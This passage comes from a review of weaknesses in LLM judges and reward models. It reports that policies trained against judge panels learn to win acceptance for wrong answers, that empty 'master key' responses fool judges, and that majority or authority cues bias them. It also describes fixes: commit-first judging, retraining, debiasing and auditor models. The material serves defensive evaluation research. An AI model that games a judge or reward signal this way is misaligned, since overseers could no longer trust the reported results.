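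Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer goes by how plausible an answer looks, and the judges largely agree about that. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it, which rises with s. Even if the judges decide independently once s is fixed, averaging over all wrong answers gives

E[q₁(s) q₂(s) q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

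because the answers that one judge finds convincing tend to convince the others. Training makes wrong answers more plausible, which pushes every qᵢ towards 1 and the panel's false acceptance rate with them. The same is true of a majority vote, or of any rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. The argument assumes that plausibility drives every judge. A judge that redid the calculation would break the assumption, and its veto would be worth having.

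Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which Zhou kept out of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

Panels gain little even when nobody is exploiting them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% on one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, while the panel of nine scored 77.7%. On another set, the judges were right only 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose judges voted independently, even with access to the correct labels.

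More capable judges can share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which averaged 92% accuracy on 400 answer pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models and 0.07 between frontier models and small ones. Adding the five small models to a panel of six frontier judges made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three frontier judges from different companies did better, at 93.3%.

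### Fixing the judge's answer first

In commit-first judging, the judge writes its own final answer in a set format, then compares that answer with the response and accepts the response only if the two match. In Zhou's main version, the response stays in the judge's prompt throughout. A stricter version has the judge solve the problem without seeing the response.

| What Qwen3-4B does as judge | Wrong answers accepted | Questions in the test |
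|---|---|---|
| Scores the response it is shown | 0.906 | 1,319 |
| Is told to recompute the answer before scoring | 0.719 | 128 |
| Commits to its own answer, with the response visible | 0.012 | 128 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the response | 0.010 | 1,319 |

The commit-first figure of 0.012 represents only about one wrong answer out of roughly 90, so the true rate could be several times higher. The last row is more reliable because it covers over 1,000 wrong answers. The judge in that row also accepted 97% of right answers, so it wasn't rejecting answers indiscriminately.

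Telling the judge to recompute the answer, a similar-sounding repair, left the false acceptance rate above 70%. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer draws the judge towards it unless the judge has already committed to its own. GPT-4 behaved this way in the 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, where its own solutions often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. The prompt's format may be a simpler, additional reason. Zhou's standard prompt puts the score before the explanation, and the recompute instruction appears to have been added to that prompt. If so, the judge couldn't write out a calculation before scoring, and part of the benefit of committing to an answer may come from having to work through the problem.

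The method has a guaranteed ceiling. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it accepts a wrong response only when it has produced the same wrong answer, and that can't happen more often than the judge is wrong. Therefore

F ≤ 1 − c

where c is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, so the ceiling was about 0.07. The measured rate was much lower because two models seldom arrive at the same wrong number. With only two possible answers, any mistake by the judge would match the wrong response, and F would equal the ceiling.

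The ceiling also works as a test. If a judge supposedly solves problems for itself but accepts wrong answers more often than its own error rate allows, the responses must be influencing it. They clearly influenced the recomputing judge, which accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719 against a ceiling of 0.07.

Zhou then repeated the original training with verdicts from the judge that solved each problem without first seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so removing the false reward did not by itself make the policy better at mathematics.

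### Why solving the question can help or hurt

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept empty responses because they solve the question themselves. This seems to conflict with commit-first judging, which requires every judge to solve the question.

The difference is probably in how the judge then uses its own solution. Zhao and colleagues describe a judge that compares its solution with the reference and overlooks the response, while Zhou describes one that blends its solution with the response until they agree. A commit-first judge finalizes its solution and then compares it only with the response, so it should reject an empty response, which contains no answer to match. This explanation is an inference that neither study tested. A simple check would be to give a commit-first judge a few hundred empty responses.

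### When the judge's own answer is wrong

The ceiling offers little protection if the judge is often wrong. Zhou showed this by having judges pick one of 16 candidate programs for each of 120 coding problems. When a 1.7-billion-parameter judge didn't commit to its own solution first, the share of its picks that it passed exceeded the share that worked by 0.588. Committing first widened this gap to 0.637. It narrowed the 8-billion judge's gap, but only from 0.378 to 0.227, and a 14-billion judge that committed first still had a gap of 0.225.

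*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same weakness in a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in 12 rounds of eight, and the best two from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests, which did not affect selection, measured whether the programs worked. The table counts programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden test, in two runs of 96 programs each.

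| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having Opus commit to its own program first removed the problem, because that program was correct. On the duration task, Opus's own program accepted badly formed input, and programs with similar faults scored well. At the end of one run, the programs passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, the same fraction as the judge's own program, but the evaluation score was 0.99.

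Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve sample tasks before relying on the method. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly predicted trouble. But it solved the interval task only once in three attempts, so its success there may have been partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times, and with ordinary judging it let through only 4 faulty programs out of 96. The study covers four small tasks, two of which were too easy to show any effect. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

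Gozel found 24 suitable judge configurations in eight popular evaluation frameworks. None of them uses commit-first judging, and nine tell the judge to work through the problem when it can already see the response. An operator who wants this protection will therefore probably have to build it.

1. Have the judge solve a few hundred tasks without seeing any responses, and compare its answers with known ones. Do this separately for each type of task.
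2. Require the answer in a fixed format, and let a program make the comparison where an exact match is possible.
3. Measure false acceptances on wrong responses. If the rate is above the judge's own error rate on the same questions, the judge isn't answering independently.
4. Measure false rejections too. A judge that can't solve a problem will reject a policy that can, which matters more as the policy improves.
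5. Where the judge often fails, use reference answers or hidden tests instead.

Many judging tasks, such as grading essays or deciding whether a command exceeds a user's request, have no single right answer for the judge to commit to. For these, Zhou suggests committing to grading criteria or runnable tests, but leaves this to future work. A monitor could also list the actions a request permits before it looks at what the agent did, though neither study tests that. For now, the monitor's operator has to rely on training it or on partial measures such as averaging its scores with thinking on and off.

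### Retraining on empty responses

To stop judges from accepting empty responses, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 bad responses to a set of 160,000 graded ones. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just announces that a solution will follow. They labelled these sentences as incorrect, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set, and called the resulting models Master-RMs.

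| Judge (7 billion parameters) | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with human graders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as released | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, with the 20,000 added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the average improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The added examples mattered more in the worst cases, and they barely reduced clean accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter Master-RM did slightly worse on empty responses, at 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst.

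The tests reused the ten empty responses described earlier. None was in the training data, so the judges had learned more than a list of phrases, but most were stock openers much like the training examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that announce a check of the work. The added examples also include no fluent solutions with a mistake, the kind that fooled the judges in Zhou's experiment. Blocking one weakness can also lead a policy to find another, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*.

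### Training that makes a cue uninformative

A judge may follow a majority claim because such claims were often right in its training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning to remove that incentive. They added a claim about majority opinion to each of 4,637 two-option questions. Half of the claims favored the right answer and half the wrong one. The model got a reward for a correct answer, a bonus if the majority was wrong and it still answered correctly, and a penalty for agreeing with a wrong majority. It got no bonus for agreeing with a correct majority.

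After training, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions from new subjects rose from 70.1% to 83.3% when the majority was wrong. Untrained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 72.5% and 75.2%, so targeted training helped more than using a larger model. Accuracy without any cue also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, a general improvement more than half as large as the gain when the majority was wrong.

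A model that ignored a cue would be equally accurate whichever answer the cue favoured. The next table shows how accuracy in the published results varied with the answer the cue favoured.

| Cue | Before training: cue on right answer / wrong answer | After training: cue on right answer / wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority claim (used in training) | 83.8% / 70.1% | 91.9% / 83.3% |
| Expert endorsement | 82.5% / 73.1% | 87.9% / 75.6% |
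| Irrelevant remark | 78.8% / 45.9% | 77.5% / 85.0% |

| Position of the right answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First / second | 93.2% / 47.7% | 90.4% / 40.9% |

Training narrowed the difference for majority claims from 13.7 points to 8.6, but the model still followed them to some extent. For expert endorsements, the difference grew from 9.4 points to 12.3, although the paper lists authority among the biases to which resistance transferred. Position bias also grew slightly. The large gain on irrelevant remarks is hard to interpret because the untrained model's results for this cue are almost identical on two different sets of questions, which suggests a copying error.

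The balanced design did matter. When the researchers trained only on wrong majorities, the model learned to oppose the majority, and the share of answers it kept when the majority was right fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. Debiasing data carries the same risk if it always puts the suspicious feature on the worse answer, as most of the tests in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* did.

All these tests used multiple-choice questions with artificial cues. The method still needs testing on judges that grade open-ended responses, where an endorsement may be harder to separate from the content.

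### A second model as auditor

An operator who can't retrain a judge can have another model review its work. In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered questions containing a misleading cue. A second model then read the question, the cue and the first model's reasoning before giving the final answer. The second model received no warning about bias. The test covered four kinds of cue and used 50 questions from each of four subjects.

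The table shows three of them. Each cell gives the second model's accuracy when it answered alone, followed by its accuracy as auditor.

| Second model | False majority | False authority | User's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% → 88.7% | 78.0% → 82.8% | 59.5% → 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% → 57.5% | 59.0% → 71.5% | 88.5% → 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% → 40.0% | 82.0% → 50.0% | 88.0% → 71.5% |
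| *Qwen2.5-72B with no auditor* | *83.0%* | *66.5%* | *65.5%* |

Kimi-K2.5 resisted the cues best overall when it worked alone but was a poor auditor. Deferring to the first model can't fully explain this, because on majority claims an auditor that copied Qwen's answers would have scored 83%, more than twice Kimi's result. The cause is unclear, but an operator shouldn't choose an auditor by how well it resists bias when working alone.

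The researchers therefore chose a different auditor for each cue, using half the questions to choose the auditors and the other half to test them. This raised average accuracy to 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% with no audit. Nearly all the advantage over GPT-4o came from using GLM-5 when the user had stated an opinion. The method requires the operator to know which cue a prompt contains, which is rarely possible when someone is trying to manipulate the judge. Each test cell had only 100 questions.

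Replacing the judge might work as well as auditing it. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 88.6% across the four cues on the full set of questions, with no second model and no information about the type of cue. Auditing makes more sense when cost, privacy or a contract ties the operator to a particular judge.

An auditor that sees the first verdict may also be influenced by it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested a simpler case by giving judges a random low score, presented as an earlier evaluation of the same answer, and concluded that such scores compromise a judge's independence. For questions with a definite answer, the auditor could commit to its own answer before reading the first judge's reasoning, which would combine the two repairs.
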